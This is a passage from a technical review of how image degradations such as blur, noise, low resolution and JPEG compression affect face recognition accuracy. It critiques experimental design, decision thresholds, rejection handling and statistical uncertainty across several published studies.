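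Pangelinan and colleagues chose σ = 4 as their moderate blur because it is the middle of NIST's range, but the middle setting does not necessarily do moderate damage, especially to faces of a different size. They had a better reason for choosing their moderate resolution, 18 by 18 pixels with about 6 pixels between the eyes. Earlier work had found that it affected recognition about as much as the σ = 4 blur. However, an experiment cannot show which of two degradations is more harmful if the researcher chose them because they do similar harm. Pangelinan and colleagues report that the type of degradation mattered far less than its severity, which is probably partly a result of how they chose the levels.

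The problem grows when researchers copy levels from another field. Kang and colleagues took many of their settings from a software library written to degrade general photographs. Its strongest defocus disc has a radius of 10 pixels, which makes it 21 pixels across. That is 9% of the width of a 224-pixel photograph, a common size in object recognition, but 19% of the width of a 112-pixel face crop and 60% of the distance between the eyes. "Level 5" is therefore much harsher on the face crop, even though the code and the parameter are the same.

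The same difficulty arises within a single study when networks have different input sizes. Three of the four networks that Grm and colleagues compared take images 224 pixels wide, and the fourth, GoogLeNet, takes images 299 pixels wide. If a researcher resizes the photographs and then blurs them all by 4 pixels, the blur is a third stronger relative to the face in the smaller images. Blurring before resizing gives every network the same relative blur.

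Other degradations need scales of their own:

- For lower resolution, the number of pixels left between the eyes is more informative than a percentage. Shrinking to 8% leaves 82 pixels of an image 1,024 pixels wide, but only 9 of a 112-pixel crop.
- Noise weakens when software shrinks the image afterwards. Averaging blocks of *r* by *r* pixels divides the standard deviation of independent noise by *r*, so noise of σ = 40 falls to 10 if the face then shrinks by four. Some programs also put white at 1 instead of 255. The noise levels that Kang and colleagues list, 0.08 to 0.38, correspond to about 20 to 97 on the usual scale.
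- JPEG quality numbers are not evenly spaced. In the widely used libjpeg software, for settings below 50, the step sizes grow roughly as 50 divided by the quality number. Going from 25 to 7, the range that Kang and colleagues used, raises the steps from 2 to about 7 times the standard table.

The levels also have to be close enough together to show where accuracy begins to fall. *FaceMoE* (2026), which presents a recognition model for low-resolution faces, includes a test with blurs of σ = 1 and σ = 5. Accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of web photographs, was 99.7% at the first level and 76.5% at the second. The model may start to fail at 2 or at 4, and two levels are too few to tell which. Grm and colleagues used 19 levels from 2 to 20, which is enough to plot a curve. A short pilot run can locate the steep part of the curve, where most of the levels should go.

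### Before or after the software finds the face

A researcher can degrade the whole photograph before the software looks for a face, in which case the results include any damage to detection and alignment. Degrading only the small aligned crop that goes into the network isolates the effect on the embedding.

Yang and colleagues tested seven programs that estimate the distance between the eyes, running each on the same portraits at eight levels of blur. As blur increased, the estimates moved further from those for the sharp originals. One program returned no estimate for 10 of the sharp images and 31 of the most heavily blurred ones.

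Kang and colleagues aligned their photographs before degrading them, so the 19 open models in their study received well-positioned faces at every severity level. This made the models' task easier than that of a complete system. The three commercial services ran their own detection and found no usable face in 35%, 26% and 20% of cases, averaged over 20 degradations. Robustness figures for the open models do not measure this kind of failure.

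The order of steps also changes how much an operation degrades the image. JPEG blocks are always 8 pixels wide. On a face 600 pixels wide, each block covers about one seventy-fifth of the width, and shrinking the face to 112 pixels averages much of the damage away. If the researcher compresses the finished 112-pixel crop instead, each block covers one-fourteenth of the width, and no later resizing smooths the damage.

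The researcher learns more by running both designs than by running either alone. In the second run, the researcher finds the landmarks on the clean photograph and uses them to crop the degraded one. Suppose misses rise from 2% to 9% when the software finds the face in the blurred photograph itself, but only to 5% with the clean landmarks. Poor detection and alignment then account for 4 of the 7 extra percentage points, so an engineer would know to improve the detector as well as the network.

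### One image or both

Most of these experiments degrade only the probe, as Karahan and colleagues, Bhatta and colleagues, and *FaceMoE* did. This suits a search in which police compare a surveillance picture with good custody photographs. Degrading both images suits other uses, such as linking two surveillance pictures of an unknown person.

The two designs can produce different kinds of error. Suppose, for illustration, that one person's clean embedding is (1, 0, 0) and a stranger's is (0, 1, 0), and that heavy blur adds 1 to the third number of any embedding. The scores are then:

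| Comparison | Both clean | One blurred | Both blurred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same person | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Different people | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Blurring one image lowers the similarity score for two photos of the same person, which causes misses. Blurring both images gives photos of two strangers something in common, which raises their score. Real degradation also removes identifying detail, so the same-person score would not return to 1 when both images are degraded. Still, the example shows why a result from one design may not hold for the other.

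Sarıtaş and Ekenel tested both designs, degrading either one image in a pair or both. When they changed only the exposure, accuracy was almost the same in the two designs. When they shrank images by a factor of eight, accuracy differed clearly between them. When they applied several degradations together, accuracy generally fell less if one image stayed clean. They report overall accuracy, which does not separate misses from false matches, so their results cannot show whether shared defects made strangers look alike.

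### Random noise and repeated runs

Blurring an image with the same settings always gives the same result, but noise is random, so two runs with identical settings give slightly different images and sometimes different decisions. Sarıtaş and Ekenel ran each condition with noise five times and averaged the results.

Repetition reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the noise. Five noisy versions of 1,000 pairs show the same people in the same poses, so treating them as 5,000 independent pairs would make the standard error too small, by a factor of up to √5, or about 2.2. To estimate how much the result might change with other people, a researcher has to resample the people and keep all five versions of each person's images together.

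The random seed is the number that determines the software's sequence of random draws. If the program adds noise to both images and restarts from the same seed for each, both receive exactly the same pattern of specks. The network may respond to that pattern and score strangers as more similar, which would not happen with noise from two real photographs.

### Which results to leave out

Exclusions can change a result as much as the degradation itself. The most common reason for excluding a photograph is that the software finds no face in it. With Gaussian noise, one of the commercial services that Kang and colleagues tested rejected 90% of cases and was right in 99% of those it accepted. Its accuracy was 10% when every rejection was counted as an error. Both figures are correct, but the 99% covers only the easiest tenth of the test, and the 10% is also flawed because it counts rejected non-mated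 pairs as errors. A report should give separate rejection rates for mated and non-mated comparisons.

Cuellar and colleagues instead set the software to compute an embedding even when it detected no face, where a deployed system would normally stop. This keeps every image in the analysis, but some embeddings may come from a badly placed crop. The researchers acknowledge that this choice may lower accuracy.

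Researchers sometimes exclude whole conditions. Sarıtaş and Ekenel combined every setting of five operations, which makes 11,760 combinations, counting those that omit some operations. When several operations were at their extreme settings, accuracy came close to 50%, the level of guessing, and the sample faces were unrecognisable. They therefore excluded every combination with more than one extreme setting from their averages. The decision is sensible and they report it openly, but they made it after a preliminary look at the results, and excluding fewer combinations would have lowered the averages. Where possible, researchers should fix such rules before they see any error rates.

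### A reporting checklist

Small gaps in a description can make an experiment impossible to repeat. To add salt-and-pepper noise, Karahan and colleagues describe drawing a random number from 0 to 255 for each pixel, then turning the pixel black if the number is below a parameter between 2 and 10, and white if it is above that parameter. Taken literally, this rule makes almost the whole picture white. They probably meant to turn a pixel white only if its number is above 255 minus the parameter.

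Kang and colleagues give the density of their salt-and-pepper noise as 0.01% to 0.5% of pixels. In a crop of 112 by 112 pixels, the lowest level would change about one pixel, yet one commercial service rejected every image with this kind of noise. The numbers are probably fractions, which would make the range 1% to 50%. Published code helps settle such questions, and Sarıtaş and Ekenel have released theirs.

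Another group could repeat an experiment if the report gave the following:

- the image collection, the number of people and photographs, and any defects already present in them
- how the researchers chose probes and gallery images, with confirmation that they come from different photographs, and the time between the two
- the formula for each operation, including the blur window, the interpolation method in both directions and the value that a contrast change leaves fixed
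- the software and its version, the number range of the pixels, and where rounding and clipping take place
- every severity level, with the size of the image at that point and the distance between the eyes
- the order of detection, alignment, cropping, resizing and degradation, and whether the landmarks came from the clean or the degraded image
- whether the operation applied to the probe, the gallery image or both
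- the number of random repetitions, the seeds, and how the error estimates allow for repeated use of the same people
- the recognition model, its training data and input size, and whether its training included similar degradations
- the decision threshold, how the researchers set it, and whether it stayed fixed
- the rejection rate at each severity level and how rejections entered the error rates
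- every excluded image or condition, and whether the rule came before or after the results
- the change in mean brightness, contrast and sharpness that each operation actually produced, with sample images at every level

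## How should errors be measured, and why does the threshold matter?

Two laboratories can blur the same photographs, test the same software and correctly report very different results because they use different decision thresholds. One keeps the threshold it set on good images (a fixed threshold) and finds that the software misses half of the people it should match. The other chooses a new threshold to suit the blurred images (a re-tuned threshold) and finds an error rate of 2.6%.

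### One set of scores, two results

Suppose mated scores on good images follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and non-mated scores follow one with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.08. A threshold of 0.40 is three standard deviations below the mated mean, so the system misses about 0.1% of mated pairs. It is 4.4 standard deviations above the non-mated mean, so about six non-mated pairs in a million match falsely.

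A researcher now degrades the probes. The mated mean drops to 0.40 and nothing else changes. At the fixed threshold, half of the mated scores are too low and the system misses 50% of mated pairs. To re-tune, the researcher looks for the threshold *t* that makes the two error rates equal:

(0.40 − *t*) / 0.10 = (*t* − 0.05) / 0.08

The solution is about 0.206, which is 1.94 standard deviations from each mean, so both error rates are 2.6%.

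| Images and threshold | Mated pairs missed (FNMR) | Non-mated pairs matched (FMR) | Accuracy on equal numbers of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good images, 0.40 | 0.1% | 0.0006% | 99.9% |
| Degraded images, fixed at 0.40 | 50% | 0.0006% | 75.0% |
| Degraded images, re-tuned to 0.206 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 97.4% |

False matches have become more than 4,000 times as common, although accuracy has fallen only from 99.9% to 97.4%. The false match rate at the new threshold is about 1 in 39, so in a gallery of 1,000 people, an average of 26 strangers would score above the threshold in every search. A draft of NIST's identity guidelines tightened the required rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, according to the trade news site Biometric Update. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate for deployed systems at one in a million or lower.

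### A popular protocol that re-tunes

Many degradation studies use Labeled Faces in the Wild, whose standard protocol re-tunes the threshold. The test has 6,000 pairs, half of them mated, in ten equal parts. In *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, Huang, Ramesh and colleagues describe a procedure in which the researcher sets the threshold on nine parts, measures accuracy on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test once. The threshold is therefore never tested on the pairs used to set it. But if the researcher blurs all ten parts, the threshold is set on blurred images and adapts to the blur.

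Grm and colleagues followed this protocol and chose a threshold separately for each part. Sarıtaş and Ekenel used the same dataset but kept the thresholds from a run on the original images for every degraded run. Both studies report "verification accuracy", but comparing their figures directly would mix the effect of the degradation with the effect of the threshold.

Choosing a threshold on a small clean test and keeping it for degraded images can be close to arbitrary, because when good images separate mated and non-mated pairs almost perfectly, many thresholds are equally accurate. In the example above, thresholds of 0.32 and 0.36 would each produce only about one error in 6,000 good pairs. After the degradation, a threshold of 0.32 would miss 21% of mated pairs, while 0.36 would miss 34%. It is better to set the threshold at a stated false match rate, using a large number of non-mated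 pairs.

Even then, the rate may differ on other images. *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification* (2026), a study of partly covered faces, sets its thresholds on one group of images and applies them unchanged to another. It reports the false match rate measured on the second group, because this can differ from the target set on the first.

### What re-tuning holds constant

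A researcher who re-tunes must choose a goal for the new threshold. The goal is high accuracy in the standard protocol for Labeled Faces in the Wild, and it was equal error rates in the example. A third option is to hold the false match rate constant. *Optimizing Image Preparation and Compression for Face Recognition within 1024 Bytes* (2026) does this for several compression methods and lists the threshold and misses for each at a false match rate of 0.01%.

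In the example, holding the false match rate constant would leave the threshold at 0.40, because the non-mated scores did not change. If the degradation had also raised the non-mated mean from 0.05 to 0.15, the old threshold would have produced almost 150 times as many false matches. Restoring the original rate would have required a threshold of 0.50, at which the system would have missed 84% of mated pairs. Re-tuning the threshold can therefore increase the number of misses as well as reduce it.

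Dai and colleagues measured these two effects separately in a study of a different problem. Face recognition models learn from web photographs of celebrities, and many of the same celebrities appear in the test sets. At a false match rate of one in a million, one model missed 1.38% of mated pairs when the test included these celebrities and 19.14% after the researchers removed them. At the old threshold of 0.339, the model would have missed only 4.72% of the remaining pairs. The rest of the increase came from raising the threshold to 0.527, which was necessary to keep the same false match rate because pairs of different people from outside the training data sometimes got much higher scores.

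A degradation study can report three figures: misses on good images, misses on degraded images at the old threshold, and misses on degraded images after resetting the threshold to restore the original false match rate. Fixed thresholds are also risky because a threshold set on people from the training data may be far too low for everyone else.

### An experiment with both kinds of threshold

Pangelinan and colleagues compared fixed and re-tuned thresholds in a one-to-many search. They asked whether a system can determine if the person in a probe image is in the gallery. This matters in police work, where every candidate returned for an unenrolled person is a false lead.

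They ran the portraits from the MORPH collection described earlier through ten models of AdaFace, a recognition method suited to low-quality images. The models had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting values. Four galleries each held 12,926 people, with one, two, three or four images per person, and five held between 2,500 and 12,500 people, with two images per person. The nine galleries and four versions of each probe (the original, the σ = 4 blur, and resolutions of 18 by 18 and 14 by 14 pixels) gave 36 combinations.

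The fixed threshold was 0.495, the point of equal error for original probes and two images per person. The re-tuned threshold was the point of equal error for each combination, and it ranged from 0.296 to 0.519, depending mostly on probe quality. The researchers could find it only because they knew which probes had a match in the gallery.

The third method used no score threshold. Each of the ten models returned its top-ranked person, and the system treated the probe as enrolled only if all ten returned the same person. The reasoning is that a true match should come first in every model, while different models tend to pick different strangers. The table gives the range across the nine galleries.

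| Probe | Fixed threshold: enrolled accepted | Re-tuned: enrolled accepted | Re-tuned: unenrolled accepted | Consensus: enrolled accepted | Consensus: unenrolled accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 98.9–99.8% | 99.6–99.9% | 0.1–0.5% | 99.9–100% | 5.7–8.3% |
| Blur, σ = 4 | 22.6–45.3% | 87.5–94.6% | 5.3–12.2% | 79.2–93.2% | 2.4–4.1% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | 22.8–43.7% | 86.6–93.7% | 6.5–13.7% | 78.1–91.4% | 3.2–4.2% |
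| 14 × 14 pixels | 0.6–1.7% | 63.2–71.8% | 27.9–37.7% | 27.7–46.3% | 1.6–2.8% |

At the lowest resolution, the system with the fixed threshold rejected almost every enrolled person. Re-tuning the threshold seems to get most of them accepted, but the system then also accepted about a third of the people who were not in the gallery. It ranked the right person first for only 66% to 84% of the enrolled probes that passed the re-tuned threshold. Multiplying this range by the range of acceptance rates shows that 42% to 60% of all enrolled probes led to the right person. With consensus, the identity was right for 97% to 99% of the enrolled probes that the system accepted.

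Pangelinan and colleagues describe the re-tuned threshold as the best possible, and report that consensus matches it on degraded images without tuning. But the re-tuned threshold is the best only among thresholds that balance the two errors. They also tried thresholds that maximize accuracy, defined as the average of the percentages of enrolled and unenrolled probes classified correctly. At the lowest resolution, these thresholds beat consensus by 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points in all four galleries with listed results. With 2,123 people, a percentage near 65% has a standard error of about one point, so it is best to treat the methods as similarly accurate.

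In consensus, the number of models that must agree also works much like a threshold. With two models instead of ten, the system accepted 52% to 69% of enrolled probes at the lowest resolution, but also 24% to 29% of unenrolled ones. A fairer comparison would set the score threshold to accept about 2% of unenrolled people, as consensus does, and would combine the scores of all ten models instead of using one at a time. Consensus might still perform better, but the published comparison does not show whether it would.

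The researchers state several limits. They degraded good portraits in one way at a time, whereas real surveillance images also vary in pose, lighting and expression. All the people were Black men, so the experiment could not compare demographic groups. The ten models were very similar, and more varied ones might agree less often. The galleries were small, and a gallery of millions would give the models more chances to agree on a lookalike.

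### When to re-tune

Re-tuning the threshold is the right choice for measuring how much identifying information a degradation destroys. Suppose two degradations both lower the mated mean from 0.70 to 0.40, but the first leaves the standard deviation at 0.10 and the second doubles it to 0.20. At the fixed threshold of 0.40, the system misses 50% of mated pairs in both cases, so the degradations look equally harmful. When the threshold is re-tuned for each degradation to make the false match and false non-match rates equal, the error rates are 2.6% and 10.6%, which shows that the second degradation makes mated and non-mated pairs harder to tell apart.

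The area under the ROC curve (AUC) also measures this separation. The ROC curve plots the share of mated pairs accepted as matches against the share of non-mated pairs wrongly accepted, at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a random mated pair scores higher than a random non-mated pair. *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (Huang and Learned-Miller, 2014), an update to the original protocol, adopted AUC for methods that use no identity labels, since nobody can choose a threshold without labels.

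AUC is a poor guide to errors in use. In the worked example, it falls only from almost 1 to 0.997 while misses at the fixed threshold rise to 50%. It can also rank two systems in the wrong order for a particular use. Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026), in *Beyond ROC-AUC*, compared two models on Labeled Faces in the Wild. FaceNet had the higher AUC, 0.985 against 0.979 for ArcFace, but at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 it missed more mated pairs, 8.6% against 7.8%. AUC averages performance over all false match rates, and 99.9% of that range lies above 1 in 1,000, where few systems operate.

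Even comparing whole curves can mislead, because every point on a curve uses a threshold chosen from the test data. *The Expected Performance Curve* (Bengio, Mariéthoz and Keller, 2005) gives an example from speaker recognition in which one model looked better along the whole curve, but another had the lower average error when the researchers set the thresholds on separate data.

To forecast operational errors, a test must use the threshold that the system will use in operation. Most operators do not know how blurred the next image will be or whether the person is enrolled, so they cannot re-tune the threshold for each image. But if all images come from a camera with a stable defect, an operator with enough labelled images from that camera can set a threshold for it. A re-tuned result is then a fair forecast if the new threshold also meets the operator's limit on false matches.

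A result measured at one threshold applies only to that threshold. In the example, the system would miss 16% of degraded mated pairs at a threshold of 0.30 and 84% at 0.50. Researchers who do not know which threshold an operator will choose can report misses and false matches at several thresholds. Ahmed and Imtiaz recommend plotting the two error rates as a curve, on a scale that makes low false match rates readable, in line with ISO/IEC 19795-1, the international standard for biometric testing. A single accuracy figure does not show which error changed. Cuellar and colleagues reported the two separately and found that misses rose as image quality fell, while false positives were most common near the original quality.

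### Counting rejected images

A rejected image gets no score, so neither FNMR nor FMR covers it. Suppose a system receives 1,000 mated pairs with blurred probes, rejects 300 and misses 14 of the remaining 700. Its FNMR among accepted images is 2%, but 314 of the 1,000 attempts failed. With *R* as the rejection rate, the overall rates are:

share of mated attempts that fail = *R* + (1 − *R*) × FNMR

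share of non-mated attempts that match = (1 − *R*) × FMR

*R* may differ between mated and non-mated attempts, so each formula needs its own value. A rival system that rejects nothing and misses 20% of the pairs has ten times the FNMR but fails on fewer attempts, 200 instead of 314. Which system is preferable depends on the use. At a border gate, a rejected traveller can try again, but an investigator with a single surveillance picture usually cannot get another.

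Rejection can also make recognition appear to improve as images get worse. Suppose a system accepts all 1,000 pairs at a moderate blur and misses 50 of them, or 5%. At a stronger blur it rejects 400 pairs, including 47 of the 50 it missed before, and misses 9 of the other 600. FNMR falls to 1.5%, even though the system has become worse at recognizing the pairs it still accepts. A researcher can show this by also comparing the two levels on the 600 pairs accepted at both, where misses rise from 3 to 9. That comparison covers only the easier images, so the researcher still needs to report the rejection rate.

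The ISO standard, as Ahmed and Imtiaz describe it, includes such failures in system-level error rates and also reports them separately. This matters especially for Labeled Faces in the Wild. Huang and colleagues built it from faces that an automatic detector had found, so it leaves out photographs on which that detector failed.

### How certain are the results?

When the same pairs are tested in clean and degraded versions, the results should be compared with a paired test. Suppose a laboratory has one mated pair for each of 1,000 people. After a mild blur, the system misses 12 pairs that it used to match and matches 4 that it used to miss. If blur made no difference, each of these 16 changes would be equally likely to go either way. Under that assumption, the exact form of McNemar's test gives about an 8% chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, so the rise of 0.8 percentage points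 in the miss rate could be due to chance.

McNemar's test assumes independent pairs, but most datasets use each person more than once. Ten photographs each of two people give 100 non-mated comparisons, and if the two look alike, many of these may be false matches for that same reason. A common remedy is the bootstrap. The researcher draws people at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, then recalculates the error rate. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. To compare two conditions, the researcher uses the same draw of people for both.

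Ahmed and Imtiaz resampled pairs instead of people, and they acknowledge that this can understate the uncertainty. The reversal they report between FaceNet and ArcFace depends partly on a difference of 0.8 percentage points in miss rate, so it needs to be checked with a bootstrap that resamples people.

False matches need extra care because each comparison involves two people. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023) simulated 50 people with five images each in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*. A popular bootstrap that keeps every comparison involving a resampled person produced intervals for the false match rate that contained the true value less often than they should. The vertex bootstrap, which resamples people and uses the comparisons between them, worked well except when error rates were close to zero.

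When a test produces no errors, as often happens with good images, these bootstraps fail because every resample also has no errors and the interval shrinks to a single point. Fogliato and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for low error rates, adjusted for people who appear repeatedly. With no misses in 1,000 independent pairs, this interval runs from 0 to about 0.4%.

Re-tuning the threshold can also add uncertainty, because the new value depends on which people are in the test. Dai and colleagues therefore recalculated the threshold in each of 2,000 resamples. When an operator has already set the threshold, the researcher should keep it the same in every resample.

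Testing a strict threshold also requires many people. A common rule requires at least ten expected false matches, and an older one requires 30. The 3,000 non-mated pairs in the Labeled Faces in the Wild protocol would produce an average of 0.3 false matches at a rate of 1 in 10,000. IJB-C, a larger benchmark, has 15.6 million non-mated comparisons but only 3,531 people. Dai and colleagues estimate that, at a false match rate of one in a million, these comparisons are equivalent to only 2.7 million independent ones. That gives fewer than three expected false matches, too few under either rule. A laboratory with a few thousand people can still test a strict threshold if it sets the threshold on a much larger collection of good images and uses its own degraded pairs to measure misses.

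## Which kinds of degradation hurt recognition most?

In most published tests, noise and heavy blur hurt recognition most, and moderate compression hurts it very little. The finer rankings differ between studies, mainly because each research group chooses how strongly to apply each degradation.

### The early deep networks

In 2016, Karahan and colleagues used 3,143 photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild to search a gallery of 4,249 people, with one photograph per person. Everyone they searched for was in the gallery, so they needed no threshold and counted how often the right person came first. They tested AlexNet and GoogLeNet, two object-recognition networks that they retrained on faces, and VGG-Face, a ready-made face network. When the search photographs were undegraded, AlexNet ranked the right person first in 51.8% of searches, VGG-Face in 70.1% and GoogLeNet in 77.1%.

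Blur and noise both lowered these figures steeply. At the strongest noise, every network found the right person in fewer than 6% of searches, although the researchers note that people could still recognise the faces easily. GoogLeNet did best on clean probes but lost accuracy faster than VGG-Face as Gaussian noise increased. Halving or doubling the pixel values and changing the colours did much less harm.

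The researchers also drew dark shapes over parts of the face. Which part was covered mattered more than the size of the shape. With GoogLeNet, hiding everything below the nose cut the success rate from 77.1% to 52.5%, while a rectangle over the eyes and eyebrows cut it to 6.8%.

A year later, Grm and colleagues tested verification instead of search and added JPEG compression. They trained AlexNet, VGG-Face, GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet, a much smaller network, on the same 1.8 million face photographs, so differences between the networks could not come from their training images. Blur and both kinds of noise lowered the accuracy of all four, and GoogLeNet's accuracy fell most in each case. Strong brightening also seriously reduced accuracy. Its top setting multiplied every pixel value by nine, which turned anything above 28 white.

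Contrast and compression had little effect on accuracy over most of the range. Accuracy stayed well above 90% with more than 60% of the contrast removed. JPEG compression had almost no effect until the lowest quality setting, where accuracy fell to about the same level as under a Gaussian blur of σ = 5. Grm and colleagues think that compression and blur at these levels leave roughly the same amount of information in the image. Few other studies match a level of compression to a level of blur.

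The paper's ranking of the networks is less reliable than its ranking of the degradations. In the results, VGG-Face is the most accurate network at every brightness level, but the conclusion lists it as the one most affected by changes in brightness.

### Twenty corruptions and 19 models

The largest comparison so far is OODFace, which Kang and colleagues posted in December 2024 and revised in 2025. They applied 20 corruptions, each at five severity levels, to the 6,000 pairs of Labeled Faces in the Wild and tested 19 open models, from FaceNet (2015) to TopoFR (2024). The table gives the percentage accuracy of three of these models, averaged over the five levels.

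| Corruption | FaceNet (2015) | ArcFace (2019) | AdaFace (2022), summary table | AdaFace, recalculated from the five levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.23 | 99.50 | 99.83 | 99.83 |
| Pixelation | 98.83 | 98.46 | 99.80 | 99.81 |
| JPEG compression | 98.67 | 98.92 | 99.48 | 99.61 |
| Reduced contrast | 84.64 | 92.92 | 99.10 | 99.52 |
| Motion blur | 96.41 | 95.04 | 94.09 | 96.34 |
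| Gaussian noise | 87.84 | 93.21 | 87.68 | 92.92 |
| Defocus blur | 94.30 | 88.31 | 87.34 | 91.71 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 76.74 | 88.90 | 87.13 | 89.22 |

AdaFace has two columns because the paper gives inconsistent figures for it. Kang and colleagues also list accuracy at each severity level, and the averages of these figures do not match the summary table for AdaFace, though they do for FaceNet and ArcFace under JPEG, defocus and Gaussian noise. The discrepancy affects comparisons between models but not the order of the corruptions for AdaFace. In the summary table, ArcFace beats AdaFace by 5.5 percentage points under Gaussian noise and by 1 point under defocus. In the detailed figures, ArcFace leads by only 0.3 points under noise, and AdaFace leads by 3.4 points under defocus.

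The paper's text is also inconsistent with its summary table on blur. Kang and colleagues group defocus with colour shift and pixelation as "sensor" corruptions and write that most models lose negligible accuracy under this group, naming defocus as an example. But in the table, 18 of the 19 models lose more than ten percentage points under defocus, and the other, FaceNet, loses about five. No model loses more than about one point under colour shift, so an average over the group hides most of the loss from defocus.

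Kang and colleagues identify noise and other processing errors as the most harmful group, and salt-and-pepper noise is the worst single corruption for 18 of the 19 models. They probably applied that noise at a hundred times the printed levels, since SphereFace, an older model, fell from 98.2% to 77.0% even at the mildest level. Salt-and-pepper noise may therefore rank as the most harmful because the researchers used so much of it.

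Newer models did not always perform better under noise. TopoFR scored 99.78% on clean images but 82.18% under Gaussian noise, lower than FaceNet, which is nine years older. Across all the models, accuracy on clean images poorly predicted accuracy on corrupted ones. Kang and colleagues suggest that noise is so harmful because networks rely too heavily on fine detail. That would fit the results, but it does not explain why ArcFace performed so much better under noise than TopoFR.

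### Commercial services and the faces they fail to find

Kang and colleagues sent the same corrupted images to Aliyun, iFLYTEK and Tencent, three Chinese commercial services that do their own face detection. They chose the best threshold for each dataset, so the reported accuracy may be higher than it would be at a service's usual threshold. Tencent had the highest overall accuracy of the three.

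| Corruption (Tencent) | Rejected | Accuracy on accepted cases | Overall accuracy, with rejections as errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 99.75% | 99.75% |
| JPEG compression | 0.13% | 99.56% | 99.43% |
| Defocus blur | 5.60% | 96.79% | 91.37% |
| Fog | 17.11% | 97.60% | 80.90% |
| Random occlusion | 40.36% | 98.77% | 58.91% |
| Gaussian noise | 48.87% | 95.94% | 49.05% |

Overall, recognition was much lower with noise (49%) than with defocus (91%). Most of this difference comes from face detection, because the rates among accepted cases were almost equal, at 96% for noise and 97% for defocus. The accepted noisy cases are probably the easier ones, so noise may harm the face comparison more than these rates show. Random occlusion, which covered up to a quarter of the image with ellipses, also mainly affected face detection.

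The services also differed in which corruptions they rejected. Aliyun rejected 44% of foggy cases, while iFLYTEK rejected only 7%. Under salt-and-pepper noise, Aliyun rejected every case and Tencent rejected 86%. How a buyer ranks the degradations depends on whether they consider a rejection a nuisance or a failure.

JPEG compression lowered each service's overall accuracy by less than two points compared with clean images, to 99.2% for Aliyun, 96.3% for iFLYTEK and 99.4% for Tencent.

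### Compression below one kilobyte

Kang and colleagues tested JPEG quality only down to 7, which is already very low for a photograph, but images stored on identity documents can have to be compressed further. A barcode on a card or boarding pass may have room for only a few hundred bytes of image, while an uncompressed colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels takes 37,632 bytes.

Hurtik and Sochor (2026), in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, tested ten existing compression methods at limits of 1,024 and 512 bytes, mainly on Color FERET, a collection of controlled portraits. With crops 112 pixels wide and an ArcFace model, the equal-error rate at 1,024 bytes was 0.25% for ordinary JPEG and 0.09% for WebP, a newer format. At 512 bytes, the rate for JPEG rose to 33.4%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

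Error rates at the tighter limit of 512 bytes also varied greatly by format. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the system missed 28% to 98% of mated pairs when the images were stored as JPEG or in one of three newer formats, AVIF, HEIF and JPEG XL. It missed 6.0% with WebP and 2.9% with JPEG-AI, a format based on neural networks. Compression thus does almost no harm down to a certain file size, which depends on the format, and severe harm below it.

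Lowering the resolution can improve recognition under a strict byte limit, because a crop 112 pixels wide has only a quarter as many pixels to encode as one 224 pixels wide. Hurtik and Sochor found that shrinking faces to 112 pixels lost almost no identifying information for most models and freed bytes for the remaining detail. This benefit would not appear in a study that varied only resolution.

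The compression methods ranked similarly across 14 recognition models, so the ranking does not depend on one network. Repeated compression was riskier. Resaving a JPEG XL image as HEIF raised the equal-error rate by 16 to 21 percentage points, although most conversions between modern formats raised it by less than about one point.

Hurtik and Sochor work for Innovatrics, which sells face recognition, and their study includes a compression method of their own. At 512 bytes, that method had the lowest miss rate on Color FERET, 1.8%. They trained it to preserve the features that a face recognition model uses, which could favour it in tests with similar models. They therefore also tested it with a model not used in the training, and its miss rate was still lower than WebP's, at 0.9% against 2.6%. They also report that at 224 pixels and 1,024 bytes, JPEG-AI kept embeddings slightly closer to the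 originals than their method did, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.958 against 0.947.

### Do current models still have these weaknesses?

Recent work suggests that degradation hurts recognition, but offers less evidence about which defects are responsible. Dilaver and Riggan (2026) report in *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints* that recent methods rank the right person first about 25% to 50% less often on surveillance collections, whose images combine several defects, than on standard ones. *Lightweight Test-time Adaptation for Robust Out-of-distribution Face Recognition in Web Services* reports significant performance drops for recent models under corruptions like those caused by sensor noise, lighting shifts and motion blur. Its test set has 700 images of 70 older Korean celebrities, a group that standard collections underrepresent.

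Kang and colleagues also asked four general AI models that accept images whether two corrupted photographs showed the same person. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right in 98.98% of cases, and Qwen-VL-Plus, from the Chinese company Alibaba, in 87.76%. The two open models scored about 50% because they answered "different" almost every time. The two higher scores compare well with those of the specialised networks, but the test was probably very small, since all four percentages correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 98. GPT-4o-mini's score would then be 97 out of 98, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 94% to 99.8%. The paper gives no separate results for blur, noise or compression.

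### What recurs across the studies

Noise and strong blur harmed recognition in the 2016 and 2017 studies and in OODFace, across networks with very different designs. Colour changes did much less harm. Karahan and colleagues found that they had little effect, Grm and colleagues found that converting photographs to grey hardly affected three of their four networks, and the colour shifts in OODFace were nearly harmless. Moderate JPEG compression also did little damage in every study that tested it.

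The three studies are not fully independent, because Hazım Kemal Ekenel co-authored both the 2016 and 2017 studies and all three draw on Labeled Faces in the Wild. The compression result is better supported, since Hurtik and Sochor used other images and also found that recognition suffers slightly as compression increases, then collapses.

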